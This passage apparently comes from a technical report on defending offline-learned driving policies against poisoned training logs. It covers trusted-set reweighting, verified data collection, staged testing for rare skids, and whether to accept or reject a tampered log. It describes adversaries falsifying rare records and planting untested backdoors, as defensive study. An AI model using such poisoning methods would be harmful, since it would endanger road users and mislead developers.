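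None of these experiments includes an attack aimed at rare behaviour. The RIQL and TRACER results are also average scores, which can hide the effect of such an attack. Recent theory does not remove the need for a known budget either. An algorithm in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) takes the budget e as an input, repeatedly keeps the share 1 − e of the comparisons that best fit its current model, and refits. If rare honest comparisons fit worst, it will drop those first. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) is purely theoretical.

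### Comparing the log with a trusted set

Uncertainty alone can't separate false records from rare ones, but some data known to be clean may help. The method in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell trusted trajectories from those in the suspect log. If d is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a trajectory is from the trusted set, the trajectory's weight is

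$$w = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. A trajectory that would be equally at home in either set gets a weight of 1, and one with d at 0.1 gets 0.11. The policy then learns from the weighted log by behaviour cloning. The trusted set only determines the weights.

These weights can partly compensate for deletion. If skid recoveries make up 1 per cent of the trusted set but only 0.5 per cent of the log, an accurate discriminator gives each remaining recovery a weight of 2. Fifty recoveries then count as much as 100, though they are no more varied than before. If the adversary deletes 90 of 100 recoveries, the remaining ten need a weight of 10, but the maximum is 2. Genuine trajectories may also need a weight of up to 1/(1 − e), where e is the fraction of the log that is false, and this exceeds the maximum once e is more than half.

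The experiments used four simulated robots, with between 20 and 100 per cent of the trajectories corrupted. The corruption was noise in the states or actions, inverted rewards or shuffled next states, and did not target rare behaviour. With up to 60 per cent of trajectories corrupt, the weighted cloner kept more than 80 per cent of its clean performance. An ordinary cloner kept about half at that level.

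The results at 100 per cent are hard to explain. The method has no clean trajectories left to favour, and if all the trajectories are equally noisy, it should give them similar weights and behave much like ordinary cloning. Yet with noisy actions on Half-Cheetah, its return was more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. Other teams got only about 4,700 from CQL on clean logs of the same robot. Something besides the weighting probably contributed to the difference.

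The trusted set contained 20 per cent of the expert trajectories. A firm is more likely to verify 100 trajectories than a fifth of its log. If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of trajectories, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. Without an example, the discriminator may learn that skids occur only in the suspect log and give unpoisoned recoveries weights close to the minimum. At a weight of 0.001 each, 100 such recoveries together count for a tenth of one record, so they have almost no effect on training.

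A single recovery in the trusted set is not much better, because the discriminator may memorise that run instead of learning what recoveries look like. The developer would need almost 1,600 random trajectories for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least ten recoveries, but a test driver could stage ten in an afternoon. Adding ten to a trusted set of 100 makes recoveries about nine times as common there as in the log, so the developer should divide the recoveries' weights by nine before applying the limits.

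### Repairing the sparse region

The most reliable repair for a missing behaviour is new, verified data. For skids, trained drivers could produce it on a wet and icy test track, using a recorder that signs each run as it ends. The number of runs needed depends on what happens to the old records. The table covers the case where 50 of the log's 100 recoveries are false and nobody can tell which.

| Repair | Recoveries in the log | False share |
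|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| Add 100 verified recoveries | 200 | 25% |
| Add 400 verified recoveries | 500 | 10% |
| Discard the old ones and add 100 verified | 100 | 0% |

Discarding the suspect group requires only a quarter of the driving needed to reach 10 per cent, but it also makes the data less varied. The original skids happened in traffic on many roads, while skids on a track may all be alike. The developer can still take starting situations for tests from the old records, since a test needs a plausible state, not the recorded response. The developer could also use DAgger on the track, with an expert showing the right response whenever the trained policy skids.

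A simulator can produce thousands of skids in a day without risk to anyone, but the policy will learn whatever the simulator gets wrong. If simulated ice has too much grip, hard braking may work in the simulator, and more simulated runs will reinforce the policy's habit of braking hard. The developer should compare simulated skids with some real ones before training on them, and label them as synthetic so that an auditor can remove them later.

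Generating new recoveries with a model trained on the suspect log is riskier. If half of the recorded recoveries show hard braking, roughly half of the generated ones probably will too. The log might then contain 5,000 recoveries, enough to pass a count check and a density filter, but about 2,500 of them would be false. Generated data add no independent evidence about how to handle a skid.

### Testing in staged rare situations

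Ordinary test runs seldom reach the rare situations that this kind of poisoning targets. If a situation arises once in 1,000 runs, the probability of meeting it at least once in 50 runs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. Even then, a policy that fails in the situation half of the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing if it meets the situation only once.

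Starting the car in the rare situation, or creating conditions that lead to it, is much more efficient than waiting for it to occur in ordinary runs. A policy that fails in that situation with probability f passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The table shows how many tests are needed to bring that probability down to 5 per cent or less. The last column gives the number of ordinary runs that would, on average, contain the situation that many times.

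| Failure rate to rule out | Staged tests, all passed | Ordinary runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |

Five staged skids are enough to expose most policies that fail half of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent takes 59 successes in a row, or 93 tests if one of them may fail. The developer should fix the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance, because repeating a test series until the policy passes makes the result meaningless. A retrained policy needs new tests, especially if the developer used the old failures to improve it.

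A policy that passes all 59 tests could still fail in nearly 5 per cent of such situations. If the situation arises once in 1,000 ordinary runs, that is about one failure in 20,000 runs, so a fleet that makes 100,000 runs a day could have five failures a day. This may be tolerable if a failure is an unnecessary stop, but not if it is a crash.

The table assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the skids the car will meet. Repeating the same skid 59 times in a simulator without randomness amounts to one test. The developer should vary the speed, surface, load and bend, and include the conditions in which the removal test showed that the policy's behaviour depends on few records. Some tests should also begin before the skid, because if every test starts at 50 km/h, the developer would not see a policy entering icy bends at 80 km/h.

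Testing each of 200 named behaviours 59 times takes 11,800 tests, which is practical in a simulator but not on a track. The developer could run all of them in the simulator and use the track for behaviours where a failure would be most serious or the simulator is least reliable. Neither set of tests will reveal a problem in a situation that nobody thought to stage, or a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests.

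### Accept, repair, restrict or reject

Accepting the log is reasonable if the auditor can explain every difference from trusted earlier copies and the policy's failure rate in the staged tests is one the firm can tolerate. An unexplained difference needs investigating even if the policy passes the tests. If a signed manifest lists 50 recoveries that are no longer in the log, a person or process removed them and may have made other changes. The developer should find out who had access before training on the rest.

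If the damage is confined to a few known behaviours, the developer can repair those, retrain and repeat the tests. This works when a faulty filter dropped half of the skid records, because the filter's settings show what else it could have removed. After a deliberate attack, the developer first needs a limit on how many records the adversary could reach. Without one, the developer can't set the penalty for false records in pessimistic training.

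When repairing a policy is too slow or dangerous, restricting its use can reduce how often it needs the suspect behaviour. A carmaker without reliable ice data could disable self-driving near or below freezing. If this prevents nine-tenths of skids, it prevents about nine-tenths of the resulting crashes, but the policy gets no better at handling the remaining skids. The restriction must take effect before the danger arises, because a car that detects ice only when it starts to slide can't hand over to a driver in time.

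If the developer can neither determine how far the tampering extends nor keep the policy out of situations the tampering might affect, the remaining choice is to reject the whole log. This wastes a lot of good data if most of the log is probably sound. But if a provider has falsified 50 skid recoveries and nobody can establish what else it changed, correcting those 50 records may leave other falsified data in the log.
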